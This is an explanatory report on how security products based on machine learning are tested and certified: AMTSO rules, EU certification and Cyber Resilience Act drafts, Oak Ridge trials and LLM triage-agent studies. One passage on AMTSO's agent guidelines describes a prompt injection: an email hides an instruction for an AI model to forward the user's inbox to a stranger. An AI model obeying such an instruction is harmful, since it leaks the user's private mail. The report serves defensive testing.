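Scoring the whole product is the right approach for a buyer choosing between two products. The customer pays for the whole product, and a laboratory that gave extra marks for machine learning would reward vendors for their advertising. It would also be unfair to mark a product down for blocking a malicious link before its model had to judge the file.

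The description of an RSA Conference panel, *Evaluating AI- and ML-Based Security Products*, called buyers "bewildered" by endless claims about AI and promised arguments for upgrading the tests. AMTSO's approach works as long as the attacks in the test resemble those the customer will face. When they differ, the customer needs to know which part of the product detected the test attacks, because lists and learned models fail on different attacks.

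AMTSO's main rulebook, the *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), deals with fairness. It requires a laboratory to notify vendors at least five business days before a test starts (AMTSO's business week runs from Monday to Thursday). The laboratory must also publish its methods, its scoring and a reasonable account of where the samples come from. A vendor can become a "participant" at no extra charge, which gives it the right to check how the laboratory has configured its product and to comment on the results.

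In return, the vendor must disclose any feature that would prevent accurate testing, including one that recognises file or folder names that testers use. It must also say if it has supplied a "golden sample", a version that is built to do well in tests and that ordinary customers do not receive. Laboratories may not show the attacks in advance to only some vendors. They should disclose when they draw samples from a commercial feed that some vendors can see. This disclosure matters particularly for machine learning, because a model trained on the same feed would score better than it would on unfamiliar files.

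The standard is now at version 1.3, which SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) follows. AMTSO (2026) issued ten compliance reports between 28 July and 1 September, covering tests by AV-TEST, SE Labs and others. Such a report confirms that the laboratory followed the process, but the 2019 text states that the standard does not assure the accuracy of test results.

### What AMTSO's rules for AI agents add

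On 2 September 2026, AMTSO's members adopted its guidelines on products that protect AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act for a user, according to AMTSO's *Documents*. The draft AMTSO circulated in June excludes ordinary malware protection unless a vendor claims that it also protects agents. Most machine-learning detectors therefore fall outside the draft's scope, as do AI penetration testers. Several of its methods would still improve tests of detectors.

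Comparative tests should check, both before and after the test, that each attack works with the product switched off. AV-Comparatives already checks that malware runs before using it. A second check afterwards would help because attacks can stop working when the criminals' servers they rely on disappear, which happens often. AV-Comparatives passes a product if the machine stays clean, so every product passes against an attack that no longer works. Five such files among 1,000 could raise a weak product's score by half a percentage point, which was the gap between second place and tenth in the March malware test.

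AMTSO also gives a product no credit when the AI model refuses a malicious instruction on its own. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction for an AI assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the assistant ignores it without help from the security product, the test hasn't shown that the product can stop the attack, and the next version of the assistant might follow the instruction. Testers should report the refusal separately.

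For an ordinary detector, the counterpart is an attack that fails because the browser blocks it or Windows has already fixed the flaw. A laboratory could apply the same reasoning inside the product by running the attacks with the learned model on, then off, and crediting the model only with the difference in results. AMTSO does not ask for this, and many vendors would presumably dislike it, but some products already have the necessary switches, as the settings for HyperDetect and SPERO show.

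The draft's rule on repeated runs applies less well to file classifiers, whose scores rarely vary. Retesting one a week later may show only that the vendor has since added the file to a list. Repeated runs matter much more for products in which a language model investigates alerts and decides how to respond.

For behaviour-based detectors, the most useful part of AMTSO's approach may be its treatment of false alarms. AMTSO wants testers to include authorised activity that looks suspicious, such as an analyst's bulk export of a database to an approved destination. AV-Comparatives' live test checks for false alarms with popular websites and about 100 popular applications, which are much easier to recognise as harmless. A detector could pass that test and still raise false alarms about ordinary year-end work.

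### Who pays, and who sees the test first

Vendors pay for much of this testing. AV-Comparatives lets them enter its public tests free, then sells them feedback on the results and licences to use its logos. It also receives money from the European Union, the regional government of Tyrol and the University of Innsbruck. SE Labs' *Cyber Security Vendors* advertises private tests, which vendors use to check unreleased products or prepare for MITRE's evaluations. *Empowering Cybersecurity Through Independent, Scientific Testing*, from AV-Comparatives, also advertises help preparing for those evaluations, and says that vendors have no part in designing AV-Comparatives' own tests. TÜV Austria audits its operations every year.

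Vendors also help to write the common rules. AMTSO's board is drawn from both laboratories and vendors, and staff from Gen Digital, F-Secure and OPSWAT worked on the agent guidelines alongside testers. This arrangement protects fairly well against favouritism, since competitors would object if a laboratory helped one of them, but less well against easy tests, because no vendor has much reason to complain when every product passes.

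Vendors can often decline a test they dislike. Eleven took part in MITRE's 2025 evaluation, down from 19 the year before. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all stayed out, saying they wanted to concentrate on their own products and customers. Their absence is not evidence that they would have done badly, since preparing takes up engineers' time. But a buyer comparing Microsoft with CrowdStrike had no 2025 result for Microsoft.

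AMTSO's standard lets a laboratory include a product in a test against its maker's wishes, unless the test plan promises an opt-out. A dispute over such a test went to court in 2017, when CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs, an American testing company, to stop it publishing a test of the Falcon product. CrowdStrike argued that NSS Labs had obtained the software improperly and tested it with important features switched off. A judge declined to block publication, and NSS Labs published the results.

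In 2018 NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO, accusing them of conspiring to boycott laboratories that did not follow AMTSO's standard. The working group for the 2019 version of the standard included representatives of CrowdStrike and Symantec, and an NSS Labs representative is listed as a former member. NSS Labs settled with CrowdStrike in 2019, withdrew its results and accepted that it had not configured CrowdStrike's Falcon properly. It dropped its case against the others later that year and closed in October 2020, blaming the pandemic.

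CrowdStrike had a good point about the settings, and AMTSO's standard now classes testing with features disabled as unfair unless the test plan specifies it. NSS Labs also had a point, because if vendors can avoid any laboratory whose methods they dislike, the laboratories that survive will tend to be those whose methods vendors like.

NSS Labs is operating again. In April 2026, it published a method for testing products that protect companies' AI systems, and promised not to show vendors all the test cases in advance (NSS Labs, 2026). That should make it harder to tune a product for the test. But CIO Influence's *F5 Collaborates with AWS and Microsoft on NSS Labs Research Paper* reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft, which all sell AI guardrails, contributed to an NSS Labs paper on how to test them.

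## Can a product certificate cover a detector that keeps changing?

A certificate can cover the parts of a detector that rarely change, such as its login controls and the way it installs updates. It is less suitable for the learned model, which the vendor may replace every week. A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version and can stay valid for years, whereas comparative laboratories retest products every few months to keep up with changes.

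### What the evaluators look at

A hypothetical vendor wants a certificate for version 5.2 of its endpoint detector. The security target describes the product, the threats it faces and the conditions the vendor takes for granted, such as trustworthy administrators. The vendor then lists what the product must do: let only administrators switch protection off, install only updates digitally signed by the vendor, and log every change of settings. A vendor can also adopt a protection profile, a ready-made set of such requirements for one type of product.

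According to the legal text on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks European law, Common Criteria groups its assurance requirements, which set how deep the evaluation goes, into seven levels. It grades the search for vulnerabilities on a separate five-step scale. Evaluators mainly try publicly known flaws at the lowest step and work as a highly skilled, well-equipped attacker would at the highest.

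For this detector, the laboratory might log in as an ordinary employee and try to switch off protection. It might also offer the product an update with a forged signature and feed it malformed files to see whether the scanner crashes. A certification body reviews the laboratory's findings and issues the certificate. EU rules reproduced by Lexaris, a legal database, require the accompanying report to give the version numbers of the product's components and the exact settings used during the evaluation.

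These checks are worth having. A detector reads every file on a machine and can delete any of them, so an attacker who took over its updates could take over every customer's machines. But the laboratory has not measured how many attacks the detector catches, because the vendor made no claim about that.

A vendor could include a claim about detection, since Common Criteria allows requirements that its catalogue lacks, but the claim is hard to word. A claim that the product "detects malware" fails if the product misses a single malicious file. A laboratory could test a claim that the product detects at least 95% of a named collection of files, but the result would apply only to that collection and to the model the laboratory ran.

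### The EU's version of Common Criteria

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) set up the EUCC, a voluntary scheme through which the EU applies Common Criteria. The scheme recommends protection profiles for passports, signature cards, tachographs, payment terminals and similar devices. The latest list, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), has none for anti-malware or intrusion detection. A vendor of those products has to write its own requirements or borrow a profile from elsewhere.

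The 2025 regulation made certificates easier to check. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, must now publish the security target for each certificate in English. The published version may leave out proprietary design details, but it must include the threats, the assumptions and all the security requirements. A buyer can search those requirements to see in a few minutes whether the certificate covers a detection rate.

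### Fifty-two models a year

Suppose the vendor retrains its model every Monday. The EU scheme treats a change as major if it might weaken the assurance expressed in the certificate, and as minor otherwise. The vendor sends the certification body an analysis of each change and its effects, and the certification body decides whether the change is minor or major. After a minor change, the certification body issues a new certificate that expires no later than the old one. After a major change, the laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing any earlier results that still apply.

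The definitions suggest how a certification body would probably treat some typical changes.

| Change to the detector | What it affects | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| New model, where the security target claims nothing about detection | No certified function | Minor, or outside the evaluated part altogether |
| New model, where the security target claims 95% recall | The recall claim | Major |
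| New code that unpacks another type of file for the model | Exposure to malicious files | Major if a flaw there could undermine a certified function |
| New method of checking signatures on updates | Certified protection of updates | Major |
| Repair of an exploitable vulnerability in the evaluated part | Certified functions | Major (one of the Commission's own examples) |

A vendor that claims nothing about detection can therefore retrain its detector freely, but one that claims a detection rate and retrains weekly might need a new evaluation every week. If each evaluation took six weeks, the laboratory would finish evaluating the first model just as the vendor released the seventh. This gives vendors a good reason to leave detection out of the security target.

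Small changes can also add up, so the European Commission allows a certification body to treat a collection of minor changes as a major one. If each new model changed the verdict on 0.2% of files, then after a year the detector could disagree with the certified version on as many as 10%. A certification body that only read the vendor's descriptions of the changes would not notice, because measuring the difference requires running both models on the same files.

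The scheme's original text also includes a faster route for patches. The laboratory checks the vendor's patching procedure once, during certification. The vendor can then release certain patches and report them or submit them for review within five working days. This route covers changes outside the evaluated part, minor changes agreed in advance, and urgent repairs of critical vulnerabilities. A weekly model update might qualify as a minor change agreed in advance, but the laboratory would then have 52 models a year to review. Its original check would have shown that the patching mechanism works, but not whether each new model performs well.

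Freezing the model would keep the certificate accurate, but the detector would get worse as malware and harmless software changed. Under the scheme, a certification body can have an unchanged product reassessed against new threats and can withdraw the certificate if the product fails. But the reassessment focuses on whether attackers have found new ways to defeat the certified functions, so a frozen detector with sound login controls could pass while missing much of the year's new malware.

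### What the Cyber Resilience Act will require

EUCC certificates are voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets compulsory security requirements for most software and connected devices sold in the EU. The Act takes full effect in December 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act*. Among the products it calls "important", anti-malware and security monitoring systems are in Class I, and firewalls and intrusion detection systems are in the stricter Class II. Makers of Class I products can assess them themselves if they follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised for the purpose. Makers of Class II products need an outside assessor or a suitable European certificate.

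The harmonised standards are not ready. On 13 August 2026, ETSI opened a public enquiry on 17 drafts, each for a different type of product. By 11 November, the comment periods had closed and the drafts were awaiting a formal vote, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026), an independent guide. The wording could still change.

In its draft for firewalls and intrusion detection systems, ETSI (2026) states that "Detection accuracy rates, false positive thresholds, and signature effectiveness metrics are outside scope". The draft treats machine learning as an added feature that gives attackers more to target. ETSI's anti-malware draft, *Cybersecurity requirements for software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software* (2026), covers detection only where it affects the product's own security, for instance because the scanner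 needs high privileges. Its use cases range from a scanner inside a chat application to protection for energy and water suppliers, and none sets a level of performance.

A third draft, ETSI's *prEN 304 622 V1.0.0*, covers security information and event management systems, which collect logs and alerts from across a network. It has only about two dozen requirements and leaves much to the customer's operating environment, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

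Neither the anti-malware draft nor the intrusion detection draft sets a minimum recall or a maximum false positive rate. The CE mark shows that a product meets EU rules. A buyer who sees it on an antivirus product may well assume that someone has checked that the product catches viruses.

The anti-malware draft regulates how new models reach customers. The product must check that a detection model is authentic and unaltered when it fetches the model and again before using it. Where technically feasible, vendors must also release updates in stages, and stop or reverse them if machines start to malfunction. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. It is not entirely clear whether the staged-release rule applies to a retrained model, although ETSI lists faulty signature updates among the threats.

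Another rule in the draft covers legitimate files that the product wrongly blocks. In higher-risk settings, the product must be able to detect abnormal or large-scale blocking. If a new model blocked a company's payroll software on every machine, these safeguards should catch it. They would not catch a model that let through twice as many attacks as last week's, because missed attacks do not cause abnormal blocking.

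ETSI (2015) already has a guide to testing detection, which covers everything from choosing and specifying tests to analysing the results and includes an intrusion on an externally accessible server as an example. Detection was more likely left out of the legal minimum because that minimum has to last for years and suit very different products. A fixed set of attacks would soon become outdated, and vendors would tune their products to it. That is a fair reason to keep a detection threshold out of the law, but buyers still need detection figures from another source.

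### Is a detector just software?

If a detector is just another piece of software, certifiers already have most of the methods they need. Spring and Bawa make this argument about AI in general in *AI Red Teaming*, written for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. They point out that ordinary software can also be dangerous and unpredictable. In 1986, software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The cause was a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in the wrong order and is often hard to reproduce. In 2021, NGINX, a popular web server, turned out to have a flaw that let an attacker take control by changing a byte or so of network input. Testers have had more than four decades to learn to deal with such problems, so Spring and Bawa see no reason to develop testing methods for AI from scratch.

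They also cite Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can determine how every possible program will behave. The theorem supports their argument less than they suggest, because engineers can still prove that a particular program meets its specification. However, a learned model's verdicts have no such specification.

The NGINX flaw also differs from a detector's mistakes because NGINX's developers could correct the faulty code and add a test to keep it correct. When a learned model misses a malicious file, there may be no faulty line to correct, and retraining may make the model misjudge files it previously classified correctly.

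In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for ENISA, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) largely agree with CISA that AI is essentially software and that software standards can apply to it, with some guidance. But they also list the limits of this approach. A learned model is opaque and sensitive to small changes, and it accepts too many possible inputs for exhaustive testing. Existing standards also do too little to trace where training data came from and how it changed.

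For models that keep learning in use, Bezombes and colleagues envisage continuous validation and, if needed, continuous certification, though in 2023 they considered how to do this in practice still a research question. They also acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for how often a vendor must retrain a model before it counts as continuous learning, so a detector that gets a new model every week could be classified either way.

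ETSI's group on securing AI, active since 2019, has published reports on threats to models and on the supply of training data. However, ETSI's anti-malware draft leaves out the systems that vendors use to analyse malware and create signatures. An attacker who slipped mislabelled files into a vendor's training data could weaken the next model, which the vendor would then sign and send out. The authenticity check in every customer's product would still pass, because the model did come from the vendor.

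CISA's argument holds for everything around the model, because login controls, logs, updates and the code that opens files are ordinary software. A vendor should also apply ordinary software discipline to its models, such as recording versions and repeating old tests after every change. But to assess the model itself, evaluators need error rates on new files, records of the training data and fresh results for every version, so ENISA's argument holds there.

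In a report for ENISA, Bezombes and colleagues suggest that users who know a system's normal precision and recall could spot trouble when the figures change. This works less well for detectors. A security team can estimate precision by investigating its alarms, but not recall, because it has no record of the attacks everyone missed.

### Certifying the routine instead of the model

A certificate could cover the vendor's routine for replacing models. The vendor might promise to release a model only after it had caught at least 95% of 1,000 new malicious files and stayed below a set false positive rate. Evaluators would check where the files came from, watch the vendor run the test, and return unannounced to repeat it. The vendor could then change the model every week without making the certificate out of date.

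A model could pass by luck, so the evaluators would need to see the vendor's failed attempts as well as the pass. A model with a true recall of 94% would pass this test about 10% of the time. If the vendor trained ten such models and tested each on a fresh sample of files, the chance of at least one passing would be about two in three (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The UK's Cyber Resilience Test Facilities, which NCSC launched in 2025, might suit this kind of claim. They are a network of approved laboratories that independently assess vendors' products using a method NCSC calls principles-based assurance, in which a vendor supports claims about its product with evidence instead of working through a fixed checklist. That evidence can include how the vendor builds and updates the product, so the method could cope with frequent changes better than a test of a single version. But NCSC set up the facilities to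 assess how well products withstand attack. Unless the assessment included a claim about detection, a detector that resisted tampering could do well even if it detected few attacks on other systems.

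## What have dedicated test beds found about machine-learning detectors?

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has measured how well commercial detectors identify malicious files, which product certificates do not show. In its trials, which date from 2020 or earlier, the detectors' alarms were nearly always correct, but most of the products missed about half of the malicious files. Products based on machine learning caught roughly ten times as many zero-day files as products based on signatures. That advantage is large enough to take seriously, but the 50% figure depends heavily on how the laboratory chose its files.

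### Four detectors on a closed network

In the first experiment, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2020, *Beyond the Hype*) tested four detection products because an organisation wanted to know whether those using machine learning were worth buying. Two ran on the protected machine, one using only signatures and the other only a learned model. The other two extracted files from network traffic and classified them with machine learning. One examined each file without running it (static analysis), while the other ran it in an isolated environment and watched what it did (dynamic analysis).

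The team worked on the National Cyber Range, a test network with no connection to the internet, where simulated staff browsed websites, answered email and wrote documents. The team delivered 3,536 files, 2,554 of them malicious. Most of the malware came from VirusShare, a public archive. The files also included 403 zero-day programs made for testing and 199 polyglots, which are files that are valid as two types at once, such as a picture that is also a Java program.

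Precision was 96% or higher for all four products. Recall was 34% for both products on the machine and about 55% for both on the network. On the zero-day programs, the signature-based product caught 3.5% and the three machine-learning products caught 40%, 49% and 55%. None of them caught a single polyglot. Even together, the four missed a third of the malware. (The abstract puts it at 37%, but the table of results works out at 33%.)

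The two products on the machine both had 34% recall, but they did well on different file types. The machine-learning product caught 82% of the publicly known Windows programs but none of the Office, PDF or Java files. The signature-based product caught only 37% of those programs, but 78% of the Office files and 51% of the PDFs. Installing both would have raised recall to 57%, which a buyer could not have predicted from their overall scores.

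How well the network products detected malicious files depended heavily on how the files arrived. Of 200 malicious files, the dynamic product caught 180 when they arrived as email attachments and 145 when they arrived as web downloads. It caught none that arrived by FTP (a file-transfer method) or from a shared folder on the internal network. It was also slow, taking 17 minutes on average to raise an alarm, although an updated version had a median of about four minutes in a later test.

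### One hundred thousand files

The US Navy then paid for a much larger trial, the first of three prize contests called AI ATAC. *AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reported results for eight products. Four were machine-learning products entered by vendors, and two were signature-based baselines. The other two, a network detector and a bare classification algorithm, also used machine learning. Half of the 100,000 files were malicious, including about 1,000 zero-day programs.

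Software ran every trial in the same way:

1. It started a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with a fresh copy of Windows and one of the products installed.
2. It delivered one file and waited about 90 seconds, which gave the product time to recognise the file before anyone opened it.
3. It ran or opened the file and waited about another 90 seconds, so that the product could react to the file's behaviour.
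4. It collected any alarm, along with the processor, memory and disk use, and shut the machine down.

One machine would have needed four and a half years to run all 800,000 trials, so the team ran about 2,000 virtual machines at once and finished each product in about 15 hours. Before the full trials, the team ran about 1,500 representative files to catch products that it had set up wrongly. It also blocked internet access so that no product could send the zero-day files back to its vendor (Nichols, Spakes and colleagues, 2022, *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning (AI/ML)*).

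All eight products had a precision of at least 98.9%. Their recall varied much more.

| Product | All malicious files | Public Windows programs | Zero-day Windows programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning 1 | 45% | 81% | 46% |
| Machine learning 2 | 47% | 88% | 40% |
| Machine learning 3 | 51% | 60% | 38% |
| Machine learning 4 | 46% | 71% | 28% |
| Signatures 1 | 49% | 68% | 4% |
| Signatures 2 | 65% | 77% | 4% |
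| Network detector | 79% | 91% | 59% |
| Algorithm alone | 60% | 94% | 60% |

The gap in the last column is far too wide to be due to chance. But the zero-day files in both experiments came from the same source, so the second did not independently confirm the first. All of these files were Windows programs, and Nichols and colleagues say they were created in collaboration with one company, Assured Information Security. The products might do better or worse against another author's malware. About 23% of the zero-day files escaped all eight products, compared with 2% of the public programs.

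### Why did AV-TEST report 99.8%?

Bridges and colleagues contrast their results with AV-TEST's for April 2022, when the industry average against zero-day malware was 99.8% and 17 of 20 products got full marks. They regard such tests as so easy that they don't separate the products, which is the ceiling effect again. But NAVWAR (2020), the Navy command that ran the contest, announced the winners on 3 March 2020, so the Oak Ridge experiment took place at least two years before AV-TEST's. The products had probably improved by then, though hardly from 50% to 99.8%, so most of the gap probably comes from the choice of files and the test conditions.

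File type explains many of the misses. Windows programs made up only 54% of Oak Ridge's malicious files. The first machine-learning product caught 79% of those programs and about a third of the compressed files, but nothing of any other type. Even if it had caught every file of the two types it handled, it could not have scored above 60%. Its vendor may have ignored PDFs because a malicious PDF often does its damage by downloading a program, which the detector can then stop. On a machine without internet access, the PDF could not have downloaded that program, and the product would have been marked as missing the attack.

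The laboratories also mean different things by "zero-day". Oak Ridge used files that had never been on a machine with internet access. Commercial laboratories mostly collect new attacks that are already circulating, so a vendor may have seen the same file on another customer's machine an hour earlier and passed the warning on through its cloud service. Oak Ridge disconnected the products from their cloud services, on which some rely heavily.

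Some of the files labeled malicious in Oak Ridge's test may have been harmless. The team did not validate the labels or check that the malware ran properly, whereas AV-Comparatives checks that its samples work. If one in ten of the files labeled malicious were harmless, a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of 90%.

*EMBER2024* (2025), a public malware dataset, inadvertently shows how much the choice of test files can change a detector's score. It sets aside 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all missed at first. When the files were rescanned at least 30 days later, enough products detected each one for it to count as malicious. Testing those products on the first day with only these files would have given every product a recall of zero, while testing them with only famous old malware could give close to 100%.

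An office with a good internet connection that is unlikely to be singled out by attackers should therefore expect results closer to AV-TEST's figure. Oak Ridge's conditions are more like those on a ship with a poor connection. For a company that expects custom malware, the zero-day column is the better guide, but it probably overstates how well the products would do, because nobody at Oak Ridge rewrote a file after a product had caught it.

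Two other features of the trial make it less useful to buyers. The contest rules kept the products anonymous, so buyers cannot look up the results for a product they are considering. And half of the files were malicious, which raised the measured precision. If malware made up 1.16% of files, the share Oak Ridge assumed for everyday use, the first machine-learning product's precision would fall from 99% to about 57%.

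### What a missed file costs

The Navy needed a single ranking, so Bridges and colleagues estimated what each product would cost to use on one machine for a year. They counted about $35 for an analyst to look into an alarm, $140 to clean up after a real attack, and up to $1,000 for the damage. The damage started near zero and grew fastest about a minute after the file ran, so a late detection saved less than an early one. They assumed 50,000 files a year per machine, 580 of them malicious.

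On these assumptions, the second signature-based product was the cheapest, at $206,000, followed by the third machine-learning product at $291,000. The signature-based product was only a baseline, so the prizes went to entrants. FireEye won $100,000 and Elastic won $50,000.

Which product ranks higher depends on what a zero-day attack costs. In a simplified example with rounded numbers close to those two products' results, the signature-based product misses 200 known malicious files and six zero-day files a year, while the machine-learning product misses 280 known files and four zero-day files. Each missed known file costs $1,000.

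| Cost of one missed zero-day file | Signature-based product | Machine-learning product |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $206,000 | $284,000 |
| $40,000 | $440,000 | $440,000 |
| $100,000 | $800,000 | $680,000 |

In the simplified version, the machine-learning product costs less overall once a missed zero-day file costs more than $40,000 if 1% of malware is zero-day, or about $20,000 if 2% is. In Oak Ridge's full model, which also counts alarms, delays and computing, machine-learning products start to overtake both baselines at about $35,500, assuming a 1% share. One successful ransomware attack can easily cost a company more than any of these amounts, but many zero-day files are minor nuisances.

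The number of malicious files matters just as much, and Oak Ridge had little data on it. *AI ATAC 1* acknowledges that its totals seem high. Even the cheapest product would cost about $2 billion a year across a network of 10,000 machines. The paper calls its model a worst case, because modern products block a file everywhere once one machine has detected it.

The same laboratory's earlier model, in *Beyond the Hype*, counted files crossing the network, so it assumed 125 files per machine per year, one or two of them malicious. If the later model used the same number of malicious files and kept its other costs unchanged, the signature-based product that came last would come first, at about $1,600 a year against $1,900 for the original winner. The signature-based product missed more malware, but it used less computing power and raised fewer false alarms.

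A buyer should therefore pay more attention to the recall figures than to the ranking. Oak Ridge published the code for its earlier model, so a security team can enter its own costs. In that model, having no detector is the cheapest choice if an undetected infection costs less than about $300.

### A network trial without public scores

The second contest, AI ATAC 2, tested about a dozen products designed to detect intruders in network traffic. According to Nichols and colleagues, professional testers and automated tools attacked vulnerable machines while every product received a copy of the same traffic. The team mixed in real background traffic averaging 1.25 gigabits a second and quadrupled it in some tests to see whether the products would start missing attacks. It also varied how stealthy the attacks were.

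Most of the products needed several weeks to learn what was normal on the network, and a learned model might flag the test machines simply for looking different from the others. To avoid this, the team built about 400 machines that logged in and out, exchanged email and visited websites, and gave them addresses scattered among those of the real machines. It sent its own measurements through separate network cards, so the products never saw them.

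In December 2020, the U.S. Navy announced that FireEye had won the $500,000 prize with the lowest estimated total cost. A buyer can learn a lot from Nichols and colleagues about how to run such a trial, but neither they nor the announcement gives any detection rates, even for the winner.

The Navy has since held other contests, including a week-long trial of cyber defence tools hosted by NIWC Atlantic, one of its technical centres, with $150,000 in prizes. The Navy praised the winner, Acalvio, for its usability, features and technical performance, but that praise again does not help a buyer estimate recall.

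### Testing the analyst and the tool together

The third contest included people, because a detector's alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it correctly. In *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (2022), Bridges, Rice and colleagues studied six products that gather evidence about an alarm and automate parts of the investigation. Twenty-four participants, 21 of them from Navy security operations centres, investigated staged incidents with and without the tools. With the tools, they worked faster and switched between screens less often, but their written reports may have become less accurate or complete. The participants' preferences had a slight negative correlation with their performance, so a buyer who only asks analysts which tool they like could choose the wrong one.

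More recent trials have tested assistants built on language models. The most rigorous is Bono's (2025) *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works for Microsoft and tested a Microsoft product, an agent that sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. One group worked without the agent, one saw its verdicts and reasons, and one received emails in the agent's order without being told about the agent. Each analyst judged 25 emails.

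Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Most of the gain came from letting the agent close emails it judged harmless without anyone reading them. But the 6.5 figure holds only if the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the study's 93 emails, of which only 11 were malicious. On Microsoft's larger internal samples, the agent's precision and recall were roughly 80%, which would reduce the gain to about five times.

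Bono also planted wrong verdicts. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. Bono concludes that people add little by checking emails the agent has cleared, but that seems wrong on the study's own figures if the agent's recall really is 80%. Of 1,000 malicious emails, the agent would flag 800, and the analysts would confirm 88% of those, or 704. If they also read the cleared emails, they would catch another 108 of the 200 malicious ones the agent had missed, raising recall from 70% to 81%. Reading all the cleared emails might still take too long to be worthwhile.

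*SIR-Bench* (2026) covers a harder job, investigating possible break-ins. Averaged over ten runs, its agent recognised 97.1% of 475 real incidents and correctly dismissed 73.4% of 319 false alarms. The results varied little between runs, with standard deviations of one to three percentage points. The paper puts human analysts at 85–90% and 70–80% respectively, but those figures come from general operational data, not from people working on the same cases, so they are a much weaker comparison than Bono's control group. The agent's performance also varied by type of attack. For password guessing, it recognised 99.3% of the real incidents but dismissed only 61% of the false alarms.

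Other studies have used more realistic settings. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) tested an AI defender on a cyber range against an AI attacker that imitated five known attack groups. It gave the defender a 30-minute head start and measured how long the defender took to notice the first hostile action. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes about fourteen months of fieldwork in a university's security operations centre, where researchers built an AI companion and studied how analysts used it on live cases. A field study like that can reveal problems that a 25-email experiment would miss, but it is a poor way to measure recall because a live network has no ground truth.

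### Should trials be compulsory?

In May 2021, two American research groups described the same gap in how AI defences are evaluated. Fallon and Shimeall (2021), writing for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in *An Assessment of ML-Powered Security Appliances for Situational Awareness*, said there were no broadly accepted evaluation methods. They gave three reasons: nobody can list every case such a system must handle, testing its parts separately may not reveal how the whole will behave, and the system keeps changing after installation.

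They offered buyers a structured review instead. Reviewers install the product in a trial environment and record what data it needs, what it produces, which functions use machine learning and who will maintain the model. They can do this when the product is newly installed, after training it on the organisation's data, and again once it is fully configured. The review could save a company from buying a product that needs data the company doesn't have, but it does not produce a detection rate. No common measure has emerged since then, and the recent trials variously report malicious emails found per minute, incidents recognised and time to first detection.

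Begoli and colleagues wanted their four-phase trials, modelled on vaccine testing, to be compulsory. They wrote after the SolarWinds attack, which reportedly affected more than 250 US agencies and businesses. They suggested that the government could act as an "honest broker" that sets the standards and hosts the tests. They also imagined an automated service where any vendor could submit a product to be scored against secret data. The public would see the results, much as shoppers see food labels.

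Begoli and colleagues suggest using honeypots as the placebo in their third phase. These are undefended computers placed beside nearly identical ones that run the product. If the two groups were the same size and intruders took over 20 honeypots and five protected machines, the product would have prevented 75% of the break-ins (1 − 5/20). The comparison is less reliable than in a vaccine trial because attackers choose their targets. Some will prefer the undefended machines, and others will recognise a trap and avoid it. An intruder could also use a honeypot to attack the protected machines beside it. The team suggests hiring testers to attack the network instead of waiting for real criminals, but it had not yet carried out such a study.

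Cost is a fairly weak objection to the laboratory phase. Once Oak Ridge had built its software, it needed about 15 hours to put a product through 100,000 files. The main expense is writing new files to replace any that leak, since vendors can train on those. A trial on a near-copy of a working network would cost far more. Begoli and colleagues worry that strict rules could discourage innovation or leave one vendor with a monopoly, and they concede that market forces may be enough if buyers can see how well the products work.

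The slow pace of testing is a bigger problem. The Navy launched AI ATAC 1 in July 2019 and named the winners eight months later, but the recall figures did not appear in a paper until 2023. A vendor that retrained its model every week would have released about 150 new versions between the prize and the paper. Automated retesting could keep up with weekly releases in the laboratory phase, but not in a field trial that lasts months.

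Threats change too, and no set of tests can include every future attack. Begoli and colleagues reply that people trust the common encryption methods because experts have examined them openly for years, even though nobody has proved them completely secure. The comparison only partly supports their case, because experts can study an encryption method's fixed, public design, while a commercial detector changes constantly and its vendor keeps the model secret.

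*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) describes a more modest version of staged testing, in which each stage supports only a limited claim. If a tool finds planted attacks in a controlled test, its makers may say it can detect those attacks, but not that it works in a live security centre. They need a supervised pilot before they can say analysts find it useful in real work. A company could adopt these stages without waiting for a law.

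Compulsory trials would also have to name the products, because anonymous results would be of little use to buyers. Oak Ridge got vendors to take part by promising anonymity. Vendors that accepted a trial with a prize for the winner and no publicity for the losers might oppose a law requiring every product's score to be published.

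## Why do good scores on public datasets fail to carry over to real networks?

Few researchers can afford trials as large as Oak Ridge's. Most test their detectors on public datasets of files or recorded network traffic, in which each item is labelled malicious or harmless. They train the detector on part of the dataset, score it on the rest, and often report near-perfect results. Those results seldom hold on a real network. Many datasets contain faults that let a detector score well without recognising attacks, and most contain a far higher share of attacks than a real network does, which inflates precision.

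### The DARPA evaluations

In 1998 and 1999, MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated intrusion detectors with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The laboratory's *DARPA Intrusion Detection Data Sets* calls these the first formal, repeatable evaluations of their kind. Real traffic contains passwords and private messages, so the laboratory generated artificial traffic for the tests.

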